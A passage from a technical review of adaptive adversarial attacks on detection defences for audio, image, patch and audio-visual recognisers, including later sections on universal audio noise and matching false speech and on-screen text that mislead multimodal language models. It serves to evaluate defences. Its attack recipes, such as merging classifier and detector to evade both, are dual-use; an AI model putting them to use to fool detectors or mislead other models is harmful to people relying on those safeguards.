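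The researchers then tried three attacks that took the detector into account. In one, they altered only the first half of the recording, and this succeeded on one of 50 clips. In another, they attacked the two halves separately and joined them, but the recogniser no longer transcribed the joined recording as the target phrase. Both attacks failed mainly because they could not fool the recogniser, so they are poor evidence about the detector.

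The third attack worked much better. It searched for quiet noise that made the whole recording transcribe as the target phrase and the beginning of the recording transcribe as the beginning of that phrase. Its success depended on whether the attacker had prepared for the point where the detector cut the recording.

| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Cut the detector used | AUC, wrong words | AUC, wrong characters |
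|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.518 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| 1/2 | Random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.882 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.665 | 0.682 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | Random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.832 |

When the attacker and the detector both cut at the halfway point, the detector did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their method resists adaptive attacks, and their summary of the results lists only the AUCs for random cuts, 0.873 and 0.877. Their conclusion therefore depended on the attacker being unable to prepare for every cut at once.

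### The same attack, done again

Tramèr and colleagues included this detector among the thirteen defences they tested because it was the only defence outside image classification that they had seen at three leading machine-learning conferences. They thought the third attack looked almost exactly right, but they were suspicious because it did not always succeed even when the attacker could add unlimited noise.

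An attacker with no limit on the noise should always succeed eventually, because the noise could replace the clip with an ordinary recording of someone saying the target phrase. The detector would be no more likely to flag that than any other clean recording. If an unlimited attack fails, the search has missed solutions that certainly exist, and it may have missed quieter ones too.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected a problem in how the attack ran. Carlini and Wagner's code lowers the cap on the noise as soon as the recogniser outputs the target phrase, and doing this before the search has dealt with the detector could make that second task much harder. They could not check, because Yang and colleagues had not released the code for their attack. Their own version worked as follows:

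1. Cut the recording at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and transcribe each of these beginnings as well as the whole.
2. Adjust the noise so that the whole moves towards the target phrase, and each beginning moves towards the same number of characters from the start of the target phrase.
3. Lower the cap only when the whole gives the target phrase and the beginnings match it exactly.
4. Carry on from there with the lower cap.

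Pushing the beginnings towards the recogniser's current transcript of the whole is an easy mistake to make in step 2, because the detector compares each beginning with that transcript. Early in the search, the transcript still contains the original words, so one part of the loss would pull towards the original and the other towards the target.

The attack produced the target phrase and evaded the detector 100% of the time, even when the detector cut the recordings at random points. Evading the detector raised the median peak of the noise from 41 to 46 on a scale with 65,536 levels. This 12% increase, or one decibel, is close to the 9.5% in the linear example. Because the beginnings matched exactly, the recordings got the lowest possible suspicion score at those cuts, and no threshold could have flagged them without also flagging every clean clip.

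Both teams prepared for three cuts. Yang and colleagues chose all of theirs at or beyond the halfway point, but the detector's random cut fell before that point half the time, which may explain part of the difference in results. Tramèr and colleagues prepared for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75%, and found that this was enough to cover those in between.

### An attack with no target phrase

A different kind of attack had already cast doubt on the same detector. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* to help dissidents evade automatic surveillance of phone calls. Their attacker cannot see the speech recogniser's weights and succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way.

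The attack removes sound instead of adding noise. It splits the recording into components, such as its separate frequencies, discards the weakest ones and rebuilds the recording from the rest. If the recogniser still gets the words right, the attacker discards more. The attack needs fewer than 15 queries and no gradients. In a listening test, people correctly transcribed an average of 98% of the clean samples and 90% of the altered ones. This difference (p = 0.024) did not meet the study's strict significance threshold of 0.01.

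The prefix check had an AUC of 0.527, barely better than chance, on 266 altered and 534 clean recordings transcribed by Google's speech recogniser. A likely reason is that the alterations don't need the whole clip to take effect. If the recogniser mishears a word in the first half because part of its sound is missing, it will probably mishear it the same way when the second half is removed.

The attack evaded the detector without taking it into account. The detector picked up a side effect of planting a phrase rather than tampering in general, and an attack with a different goal did not produce that side effect. The comparison with 0.936 is not exact, because the recogniser changed as well as the attack. Abdullah and colleagues left out the 20% of altered recordings for which Google returned no text. An empty transcript always matches its own beginning, so including these recordings would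 have lowered the detector's score further.

### Ten detectors of adversarial images

The audio case resembled earlier results on images. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made it harder only on simple images.

Three of the ten were detection networks. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an additional class for adversarial images. Gong and colleagues used a separate network that took the image itself as input, while the detector by Metzen and colleagues used the output of one of the classifier's inner layers.

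Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier and a separate detector together by merging them into a single network. They gave the classifier an extra class, "adversarial", with a score of (D + 1) · M, where D is the detector's output, positive for suspicious images, and M is the classifier's highest score. If M is 8, the extra class scores 10 when D is 0.25, so the merged network labels the image adversarial, but only 6 when D is −0.25, so the network keeps the classifier's label. An ordinary attack that makes the merged network choose a particular wrong label therefore also evades the detector, and the attacker doesn't have to weight the two goals against each other.

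The table gives the average size (L2 distance) of the successful changes, with pixel values rescaled to a range of 1. It adds a fourth detector, by Feinman and colleagues, which measures how close an image's features are to those of training images with the same label.

| Detector | Images | Detection of unaware attacks | Change needed without the detector | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
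| Extra class (Grosse) | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | Digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Inner layer (Metzen) | Colour photographs | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Closeness to training images (Feinman) | Digits | Effective | 2.05 | 3.81 |

Fooling the detector built by Metzen and colleagues required 34% more change to the images, but people still could not tell the altered photographs from the originals. Carlini and Wagner trained this detector on a fixed set of adversarial images, so their result does not cover the version that Metzen and colleagues hardened by generating new attacks during training. The fourth detector required the largest increase, enough that people began to notice the changes to the digits. It did not work at all on colour photographs, where it rated the adversarial image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

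The false positive rates were often high even before the attacker adapted. A detector by Li and colleagues passed an image through a chain of checks and rejected it if any of them failed. In the developers' test, the first check caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. Against a stronger attack, that check caught 62% of altered digits and wrongly flagged 37% of clean ones. The whole chain rejected 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean photographs.

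Another detector relied on a feature of the digit images it examined, not on a general property of adversarial inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which re-describes images in terms of their main patterns of variation, and found that adversarial digits relied unusually heavily on the least important patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the black border around each digit. Border pixels in the clean images are almost always exactly zero, but typical attacks change them slightly. An attacker can leave the border unchanged. The difference also disappeared on photographs, which have no such border.

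One attack in the re-examination also failed at first. One detector by Feinman and colleagues switches off random parts of the classifier and checks whether its answers vary. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with their merged network, it still detected 60% of the adversarial images because the attack's loss was badly scaled. The detector's score depended on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single setting balanced the score against the size of the change to the image. Carlini and Wagner then switched to a different objective and defeated this detector too.

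### Detectors whose developers had tried to break them

By 2020, most developers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues mainly checked whether those attacks were effective. Besides the audio detector, four of the thirteen defences they examined could reject suspicious inputs.

The detector by Roth and colleagues adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores for the different classes shift. It relies on common attacks producing images that stand out in one of two ways. Some attacks stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, which leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the answer. Others keep going and make the classifier unusually confident.

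Tramèr and colleagues avoided both extremes by copying the class scores of a clean image with a different label. This attack lowered the detection rate on small colour photographs from the claimed 71% to 17%. A more elaborate version with ten sources of noise caught only 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to avoid flagging more clean images. When the attack also took the random noise into account, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate.

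Hu and colleagues built a detector that rejects an image if noise changes the classifier's answer, or if an attack takes too many steps to change it. They tested it with an attack that combined four goals in one loss, but two of the goals had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial image that the classifier was very confident about and blended it with the original, adjusting the proportions until the mixture passed both checks. The classifier's accuracy on small photographs fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

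A third defence combined a detector with a classifier that uses random numbers. The randomness alone made the classifier mislabel 5% to 10% of unaltered digits on each attempt, so an attacker could submit the same image until it made a mistake. On colour photographs, an attack that copied a clean image's inner features succeeded every time.

The fourth defence held up best. Yin and colleagues had trained one detector for each class to recognise genuine members of that class and reject altered images of anything else. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label and the detector for that label checks it. In the other, the detectors do the classifying themselves. Tramèr and colleagues found a flaw in the loss function of the developers' own attack, after first thinking the developers had done everything right. That attack raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong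 labels, even when the classifier had chosen a different wrong label and only that label's detector mattered. The new attack picked one wrong label at a time and concentrated on its detector.

At a false positive rate of 5%, this reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point, so the remaining robustness may be real. But an ordinary classifier trained on adversarial examples achieves more than 37% without any detector.

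Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the developers of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams replied, and all confirmed that the evaluations were accurate.

### Patch defences in 2025

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a more recent comparison, had more mixed results. It tested eleven defences against adversarial patches meant to stop a network from finding people in a picture. Such a network is usually called an object detector, but this report calls it the recogniser. Many of the defences look for the patch and remove it before the picture reaches the recogniser, so they combine a detector with purification.

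The researchers used 13 attacks and 11 recognisers and measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a recogniser finds people without raising false alarms. Attacks that ignored the defences reduced the average score to 31. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76, and another, SAC, raised it to 61.

When the attacks took the defences into account, SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained largely unaffected. According to Zheng and colleagues, PAD resisted these attacks because its large image-segmentation network makes useful gradients hard to calculate. They also found DIFFender less vulnerable than NutNet, because DIFFender's random process makes the attack harder to optimise.

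Tramèr and colleagues give reasons to be careful with both explanations. One of the thirteen defences they tested was designed to make gradients useless, and its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr's team reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over thousands of nearby points. Another defence discarded random pixels and reconstructed the image. Its accuracy was 35% under an attack that calculated one gradient at each step, and 15% when the attack averaged 40 gradients per step. PAD and DIFFender may be more robust than these two defences, but difficult gradients that stop one attack may not stop a better one.

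Zheng and colleagues give a more promising explanation for the resistance of two other defences, Zmask and Jedi. Zmask looks for areas that activate the recogniser unusually strongly, and Jedi looks for areas with unusually dense, irregular detail. A patch seems to need these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. In the linear model, this corresponds to a cosine close to 1, where evading detection greatly weakens the attack. However, both defences were weak even against attacks that ignored them, with average scores of 57 and 59.

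PAD was robust but also slow, taking about 30 seconds per image. In tests with printed patches, it often misclassified people as patches and removed them, so several other defences did better. A system that has to find pedestrians in live video therefore could not use it.

### Checks for an adaptive test

These re-tests suggest several ways to judge an adaptive test before anyone repeats it. First, the attack should include every step of the defence that affects the outcome. One of the thirteen defences compressed each image before classifying it, but its developers tested it only on images made to fool the classifier without compression. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step, the attack had to change about 15 pixels, the same number as for a classifier with no defence.

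Considering an extremely strong attacker can also reveal a faulty test. The developers of another defence reported nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could change by half of its full range. Changes that large can turn any image into the same plain grey square. A classifier must give every such square the same label, so with ten equally common classes it would be right only 10% of the time. Since the reported accuracy was much higher, the attack must have been failing, as the unlimited attack on the audio detector had.

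A test can greatly overstate a defence's accuracy if the attack runs for too few steps. For one defence that combined several networks, the developers used a ten-step attack and reported 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% after 50 steps and levelled off at 10% after 250. Three restarts reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of attack reduced it to 0%.

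An adaptive attack should also do clearly more damage than an unaware one. A defence that mixed each image with others before classifying it had 63% accuracy under an unaware attack and about 57% under its developers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues used a better attack to reduce its accuracy to 44%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. The detection rate of the video detector AdvIT stayed almost the same under an informed attack, so by this standard the result needs another test before anyone relies on it.

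A detector can pass all these checks and still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any given attack, one can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust. They advise against reusing their attacks as templates, and note that existing automated attack tools cannot be applied directly to many defences, including detectors. Someone therefore has to study each new detector and design an attack for it.

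Most of these re-tests gave the attacker the weights of both the recogniser and the detector, which a real attacker may not have. Carlini and Wagner also tested the detector by Metzen and colleagues against attackers who didn't have the detector's weights. Of the images that evaded the attackers' own copy of the detector, 84% also evaded the original, and this rose to 98% when the attackers allowed 28% more distortion. Keeping the detector's weights secret therefore gave little protection for images.

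There is much less evidence for audio. These re-tests include only one audio defence, Yang and colleagues' detector, and no detector that compares sound with picture. The attack on the prefix check had to make the transcripts of parts of a recording match the corresponding parts of the full transcript, and one recogniser produced every transcript. An attack on a lip-sync detector has to fool two networks that respond to different features, but it can change the picture as well as the sound.

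## Experiments on matching sound and picture

A test of a lip-sync detector against an informed attacker would alter sound and picture together until the recogniser gave a wrong answer while the synchronisation score stayed normal. None of the experiments below did this. Ma and colleagues had both a recogniser and a detector but attacked only the recogniser. Other researchers have attacked models that compare several streams, or altered sound and picture together with no detector present. Their results are indirect evidence of how hard it would be to keep the streams matched.

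### Finding the stream that disagrees

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, built a consistency check into the recogniser. (This is a different team from the one that developed the prefix check for speech.) Their system is designed to identify which stream the attacker altered and answer from the others, rather than reject a suspicious recording.

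The experiments used EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of 39,596 first-person video clips. The recogniser labels the action in each clip with one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. Its inputs are the picture, the motion (as optical flow) and the sound, and a separate network turns each into features.

The odd-one-out network takes all three sets of features and outputs four probabilities. Three of them, o₁, o₂ and o₃, are the probabilities that an attacker has altered the picture, the motion or the sound. The last, o₄, is the probability that all three are clean. A fusion layer then computes

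output = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄,

where e₁ combines only motion and sound, e₂ only picture and sound, e₃ only picture and motion, and e₄ all three. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the picture is false, 90% of the weight goes to e₁, which doesn't use the picture. If it gives each possibility 0.25, the altered picture affects three of the four terms.

Yang and colleagues trained the system as follows:

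1. Start with a recogniser trained on clean clips, and freeze the networks that extract the features.
2. Attack each stream of a clip in turn, using gradients through the whole defended model.
3. Train the odd-one-out network to identify the attacked stream, or to answer "none" for the clean clip.
4. At the same time, train the fusion layer to give the right answer for the clean clip and all three attacked versions.
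5. Repeat with new attacks as the model changes.

The table shows how often each model got both the verb and the noun right. Concatenation, the standard method, joins the three sets of features. Gating is an earlier method that learns how much weight to give each stream, and Yang and colleagues trained it on attacked clips as well. The last row comes from models that never receive the attacked stream, so it shows roughly what a perfect odd-one-out network would achieve.

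| Model | Clean | Picture attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gating | 30.6% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Odd-one-out | 31.4% | 16.8% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Attacked stream left out | – | 21.9% | 23.8% | 25.6% |

With concatenation, an attack on any one stream made the recogniser fail every time, even though the other two were clean. The odd-one-out system kept between half and three quarters of its accuracy. When Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network's output with random values, accuracy under attack fell to zero, so the protection depended on finding the attacked stream.

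The odd-one-out network would make a poor alarm. It classified only 66.8% of clean clips correctly (guessing would get 25%), so it wrongly flagged a stream in about one clip in three. A system that rejected every flagged clip would have lost about a third of its legitimate input. These errors did little harm here because the fusion layer only reduced the weight of the flagged stream, and the other two streams were often enough.

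Detection was much better on KITTI, a collection of street scenes in which the three streams are a camera picture and two depth maps. The network correctly classified 96.2% of clean inputs and at least 93.5% of attacked ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the KITTI streams largely repeating the same information, while the sound of a kitchen often adds something that the picture doesn't show.

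Lip movements only partly identify speech sounds. The lips close for both "p" and "b", so an attacker can make a speech recogniser transcribe "pat" as "bat" without creating a mismatch with the picture. A lip-sync detector can only catch changes that would be visible on the speaker's face.

### How strong the attack was

The attacker in these tests knew the whole defended model and took ten steps of PGD. The attack had no separate term for fooling the odd-one-out network, but it may not have needed one. This system never rejects an input, so the attacker succeeds whenever the final answer is wrong. The gradient of the recogniser's loss passes through the odd-one-out network, so the attacker could use it to tell whether misleading that network helped.

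Yang and colleagues also ran an attack that did not take the defence into account. They built it on a classifier that used only one stream, then applied the altered stream to the full model. With the picture attacked, the gating method scored 22.7% and the odd-one-out system 24.5%, a much smaller difference than against the informed attacker, where they scored 6.2% and 16.8%.

Ten steps is not many, however, and Tramèr and colleagues broke another defence that had looked strong under a ten-step attack. The odd-one-out system was also trained against the same kind of attack used to test it. Its accuracy under a stronger attack could be lower.

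The attacker could also alter only one of the three streams. Yang and colleagues argue that this limit is realistic for separate physical sensors, which rarely fail at the same time. It is less realistic for someone who edits a video file, because a deployed system would normally calculate optical flow from the picture frames, so altering the picture would change the motion stream too. Two of the three streams would then be false, and they might well agree with each other. The paper leaves attacks on several streams to future work.

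### Why two streams cannot identify the false one

A consistency check that compares only sound and picture can detect a mismatch but cannot tell which of the two was altered. Suppose the soundtrack contains a "g" while the lips close as they would for a "b". The distance between the two sets of features is the same whether an attacker altered the sound or the picture.

The odd-one-out network relies on a majority, treating the stream that disagrees with the other two as the false one. An error-correcting code that repeats each bit works the same way, since two copies can reveal an error but correcting it takes a third.

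A system with two streams therefore needs further evidence to decide which one to trust. This evidence might be an abnormality within one stream, such as unusual noise. Without it, the system can reject the recording or hand it to a person, but it can't correct its answer by leaving out the altered stream.

A majority vote can also fail if an attacker alters two of three streams so that they agree. The fusion layer then gives less weight to the unaltered stream, which is the only reliable one. If there are only two streams and the attacker keeps them matched, a consistency check finds no mismatch.

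### Joint attacks without a detector

Altering both streams is enough to defeat an ordinary recogniser. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, attacked networks that identify events from a video frame and a short stretch of sound. One of their datasets, MIT-MUSIC, has 520 videos of solo musicians playing 11 kinds of instrument. The network correctly identified 88.5% of the 104 test videos before the attacks, and the table shows its accuracy afterwards. MIM, the momentum iterative method, is a version of the basic iterative method in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps.

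| Attack | Sound altered | Picture altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.0% | 25.0% | 15.4% |
| PGD | 13.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| MIM | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

A network that used only the picture was right 81.7% of the time on clean videos. When the attacker altered only the sound, MIM reduced the combined network's accuracy to 6.7%, even though the picture was still clean. Adding sound had improved recognition of clean videos but had also given the attacker another input to alter. Results were similar on Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of 15,516 ten-second clips of human activities, where MIM reduced accuracy from 72.4% to 0.3% by altering both streams.

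The middle column may matter most to an attacker who also has to get past a consistency check. The iterative attacks on the picture alone already fooled the network on all but two of the 104 videos, so altering the sound as well could add very little. An attacker could perhaps use the picture to fool the recogniser and alter the sound only to restore its match with the picture. Tian and Xu did not try this, and the altered sound would have to make up for whatever the attack changed in the detector's picture features.

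The experiments tested a network that finds the source of a sound, such as the cello in a video of a cellist, by comparing the sound's features with those of each region of the frame. In the reported examples, attacks designed only to make the network misidentify the event also made it point to the wrong region. This supports the idea behind lip-sync detection, since attacks that ignored the match between sound and picture disrupted it. The examples don't show whether an attacker could preserve the match by trying to.

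### Attacking a network that compares face and voice

Active-speaker detection, which determines whether a person on screen is the one talking, is closer to lip-sync detection because it can require checking whether the lip movements match the speech. In *Push-Pull*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) attacked TalkNet, a leading network for this task. TalkNet aligns facial and audio features, then outputs the probability that the person is speaking in each frame.

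The researchers chose 450 clips that TalkNet classified correctly, half of them with the person speaking. They measured mean average precision, which is 100% when every speaking frame gets a higher score than every non-speaking one. With this even split, random scores would give about 50%. PGD attacks with full knowledge of TalkNet reduced it to

- 99% when they altered only the sound;
- 77% when they altered only the picture;
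- 65.2% when they altered both.

Altering the two streams together therefore did more damage than altering either alone, even though the network is designed to relate them. The changes were also hard to notice. Five volunteers each compared 12 pairs of clean and altered clips with a reference clip, and picked the right match 53% of the time. With so few volunteers and pairs, this test could have detected only fairly obvious differences.

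TalkNet is an imperfect substitute for a synchronisation detector because it can often detect from the face alone that someone isn't speaking. An attack may exploit such visual cues without affecting the comparison between face and voice. Chen and colleagues also had to fool only one network, rather than both a recogniser and a detector.

The attacks worked only with access to TalkNet itself. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks on two variants of the network, one without the step that aligns face and voice and the other with a different representation of the sound. These attacks had almost no effect on the original network. A secret detector might therefore be harder to attack, though the researchers made no special effort to find attacks that would transfer.

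### Does training the features to match help?

Chen and colleagues then retrained TalkNet to make its features more distinct. A loss term that pulled each frame's sound and picture features together alone raised mean average precision under a joint PGD attack from 48% to 79%. Adding a term that pushed speaking and non-speaking frames apart raised it to 93%, and training on attacked clips as well raised it to nearly 100%. The 48% comes from a different selection of clips than the 65.2% above.

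Tian and Xu found the opposite for event recognition when they compared training that made sound and picture features similar with training that made them dissimilar. On MIT-MUSIC, under an FGSM attack on both streams, the network with similar features classified 31.7% of videos correctly and the one with dissimilar features 36.5%, a difference of five videos. When only the sound was attacked, the figures were 52.9% and 70.2%. They suggest that forcing the features to be similar discards information that only one stream contains.

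The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Detecting whether someone is speaking requires comparing face and voice, while a cello can be identified by sight or sound alone. A recogniser trained in Tian and Xu's way would need a separate network to check whether the audio and video match, because its own audio and video features are no longer easy to compare.

The near-perfect result for TalkNet also needs checking. One of the other training terms, which made the features within each class more compact, gave 89% on its own under PGD. Adding the term that pushed the classes apart lowered this to 64%, although that term had improved the combination described above. These inconsistent results might reflect how well the attack's gradients worked on each version of the network rather than how robust each version was. Attacks with more steps and other objectives could settle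 this.

### Does concealment weaken the attack?

In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that deliberately weakens the match between a clip's sound and picture. They wanted it to work on recognisers the attacker had never seen, so they trained eight networks on Kinetics-Sounds, with different designs for processing and combining the two streams, and tested whether clips altered to fool one network would also fool the others.

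They first ran four standard attacks and measured how closely the altered sound and picture matched, using the cosine similarity between the network's two sets of features. The attacks that fooled more of the unseen networks left less similarity. Zhang and colleagues concluded that breaking the link between the streams makes an attack transfer better, and built an attack that does so on purpose. At each step, it increases

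recogniser's loss − λ · similarity between sound and picture features,

where λ sets how strongly the attack pushes the streams apart. They combined this with a second technique, the temporal attack, which concentrates on features that stay the same throughout the clip. The combination succeeded in 95.2% of cases on average across the eight networks, when the attacker designed it on only one.

If an attack is stronger when the audio and video match less closely, an attacker who has to keep them matched should have a weaker attack. This would help lip-sync detection, but there are several reasons to doubt that the attack would be much weaker.

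Zhang and colleagues wanted attacks that transfer to unseen networks. An attacker who has the recogniser's weights has less need for transfer. For a given budget, adding another goal to the attack cannot raise the maximum loss achievable on that recogniser, though it may help the search get closer to that maximum. Any conflict between strength and concealment is therefore likely to matter more to attackers who have to work on a substitute.

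The correlation across four attacks is also weak evidence of causation. A stronger attack may move all the features further from their original positions, which would tend to reduce the similarity between sound and picture even if the reduction did not help the attack succeed.

Two other results suggest that breaking the match between sound and picture is not essential. When Zhang and colleagues designed attacks on seven networks at once and tested them on the eighth, the temporal attack succeeded every time, even without the term that separates the two streams, though it may have separated them as a side effect. They also hid parts of the clip while calculating the gradient. Hiding the same moments in both streams, rather than different ones, reduced transfer by at most 1.5 percentage points. The drop was small, but the hiding was only a step in the calculation and did not make sound and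 picture match in the finished clip.

The similarity they measured also differs from a synchronisation score. Their networks learned to identify activities, so the features may reflect that both streams involve a barking dog but not that the bark comes half a second late. SyncNet, the network behind the lip-sync detector, learned to compare timing. An attack could reduce one measure and barely affect the other.

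Zhang and colleagues report only the version of the attack that pushes the audio and video features apart. A direct test would be to reverse the sign of the similarity term, so that the attack keeps the features close together, and count how many clips still fool the recogniser. Repeating this test with SyncNet's distance in place of the cosine similarity would be the joint attack that none of these studies ran.

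They also used access to the weights to attack recognisers that other researchers had hardened. Recognisers trained on attacked clips did 10.9 percentage points better than those hardened in other ways, including Tian and Xu's. The paper names the odd-one-out system among its baselines, but its account of this experiment lists only the other defences. A result for that system under a joint attack would have answered the question that Yang and colleagues left open.

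### Language models that watch and listen

Models that answer questions about a video receive both its soundtrack and its picture, so in principle they could detect when the two don't match. Work from 2026 suggests that they often make poor use of having both.

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind WaveGuard, altered only the soundtrack. They looked for a single piece of noise that would make a model answer wrongly when added to any clip. On AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the best version overturned 96% of the answers that the model VideoLLaMA2 had originally got right. The model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 3.9%, far below what guessing would give, so the noise must have done more than drown out the sound, unless the model stopped producing usable answers.

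That noise was conspicuous. The paper gives its signal-to-noise ratio as −6.2 dB, so the noise had about four times the power of the original soundtrack. A quieter version overturned 56% of the answers, but its noise was still about as powerful as the soundtrack. Hussain and colleagues describe some of their attacks as having low perceptual distortion, based on a measure that compares pictures of the sound's frequencies, but a listener would probably not consider the distortion low.

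The attack's success also depended on the model and the material. The noise that overturned 96% of the answers on AVQA overturned only 14% on questions about musical performances. The reported success rates for two newer models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, were 5.1% and 4.4%, but these come from an attack that lowered the probability of the correct answer, and its success rate on VideoLLaMA2 was only 10%. The much more effective method targeted the part of the model that processes sound. It changed the internal representation of the sound less in the Qwen models than in VideoLLaMA2, especially in Qwen 3 Omni, so they may be more resistant, but the paper doesn't report how many of their answers it overturned.

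Hussain and colleagues propose checking sound against picture as a defence, but they did not test it. This would probably work well against this attack, because noise that is the same for every clip cannot match each speaker's lip movements. An attacker who designed the noise for one clip, or who could also edit the picture, could hide the mismatch more easily.

### The same false cue in sound and picture

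Planting false information in both the sound and the picture can make an attack much more effective. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added misleading speech to the soundtrack, misleading text to the picture, or both. Unlike gradient attacks, which make small calculated changes, this method adds speech and text that people can usually hear and read, and the attacker needs no access to the model.

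An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong answer that the cue suggested. The table shows the success rates for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMA-Bench, which has separate questions about what is visible and what is audible.

| False cue | Questions about the picture | Questions about the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 24.3% | 34.9% |
| On-screen text only | 50.3% | 46.2% |
| Same cue in both | 83.1% | 83.4% |

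If the two cues had worked independently, at least one would have misled the model on about 62% of the questions about the picture and 65% of those about the sound. The actual rates were about 20 percentage points higher. The cues seem to have been more convincing when they agreed, even though each stream still contained its original evidence. For example, the video might still have shown a cat while the speech and the text both described a horse.

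Newer models resisted single cues much better on this collection. Speech misled Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, on 0.8% of the questions about the picture and 6.7% of those about the sound. The model did much worse on WorldSense, where the questions are multiple-choice and the speech named one of the options as the answer. It chose the attacker's option 9.5% of the time on clean videos, 43.4% with misleading speech and 56.7% with misleading text.

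Louder added speech is easier to notice, but quiet speech still had some effect. When the speech was quiet enough that most people in a listening test missed it, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the attacker's answer on WorldSense 25.1% of the time, up from 18.3% on clean videos.

These results suggest that majority voting is especially risky. A system that treated speech, on-screen text and the visible scene as three separate streams would find that the speech and text agreed on the horse, and might discard the cat in the scene. The attacker could cause this error without using gradients, by putting the same false statement in both the speech and the text.

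A lip-sync detector would not help much either. Many of these videos show no speaker whose lips could be compared with the added voice. A detector that flagged every voice without matching lips would also reject ordinary narrated videos, including most wildlife documentaries.

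## Evidence on layered defences and on attackers with limited access

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, a system that runs both could miss anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. The figure is 1% if the misses are independent, so that a clip that gets past the first detector is no more likely than any other to get past the second, and 10% if the same clips fool both.

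An attacker who optimises against both detectors deliberately makes their misses overlap, and usually raises both miss rates as well. Even without optimising, an attacker can succeed through repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

### What a second check costs the attacker

In the linear example, evading a check on a₁ − v₁ reduced the attack's effect from 3.46 to 3.16. Adding a check on a₂ − v₂ would not reduce the effect further. The recogniser gives a₂ and v₂ the same weight, so the attacker already raises them equally. The recogniser's gradient is therefore orthogonal to the new check's direction, since (3, 1, 1, 1) · (0, 1, 0, −1) = 0. For the same reason, the new check would not catch the unaware attack.

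A check on the sum of all four features has a much larger effect. Every feature has a positive weight, so the attacker wants to raise them all. To evade this check as well as the first, the attacker has to remove the part of the earlier direction that changes the sum:

(2, 1, 2, 1) − (6/4)(1, 1, 1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

This vector has length 1, and a change of that size raises the recogniser's score by only 1.00. The attacker can now raise a₁ and v₁ only by lowering a₂ and v₂, which weakens the attack.

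| Checks to evade | Best change to (a₁, a₂, v₁, v₂) | Rise in recogniser's score | Budget needed for a rise of 3.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.87, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29) | 3.46 | 1.00 |
| a₁ − v₁ | (0.63, 0.32, 0.63, 0.32) | 3.16 | 1.10 |
| a₁ − v₁ and a₂ − v₂ | (0.63, 0.32, 0.63, 0.32) | 3.16 | 1.10 |
| Sum | (0.87, −0.29, −0.29, −0.29) | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| a₁ − v₁ and sum | (0.50, −0.50, 0.50, −0.50) | 1.00 | 3.46 |

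A layer therefore helps when it rules out changes the attacker would otherwise make, and two layers may protect no better than one. The sum check can also be only as strict as clean recordings allow. If the sum varied so much in ordinary speech that the detector had to tolerate a change of 1, the best attack against both checks would recover to 2.37.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three layered defences for image classifiers in a paper subtitled *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*. Two used components chosen to complement each other, and the third combined three independent defences. Attackers who took the whole combination into account defeated all three layered defences with little distortion.

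### Purification and detection for speech

Later work often combines detection with purification. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to a recording to drown out the adversarial change, then uses a neural network to remove the noise step by step. Adding more noise destroys more of the attack but also more of the recording.

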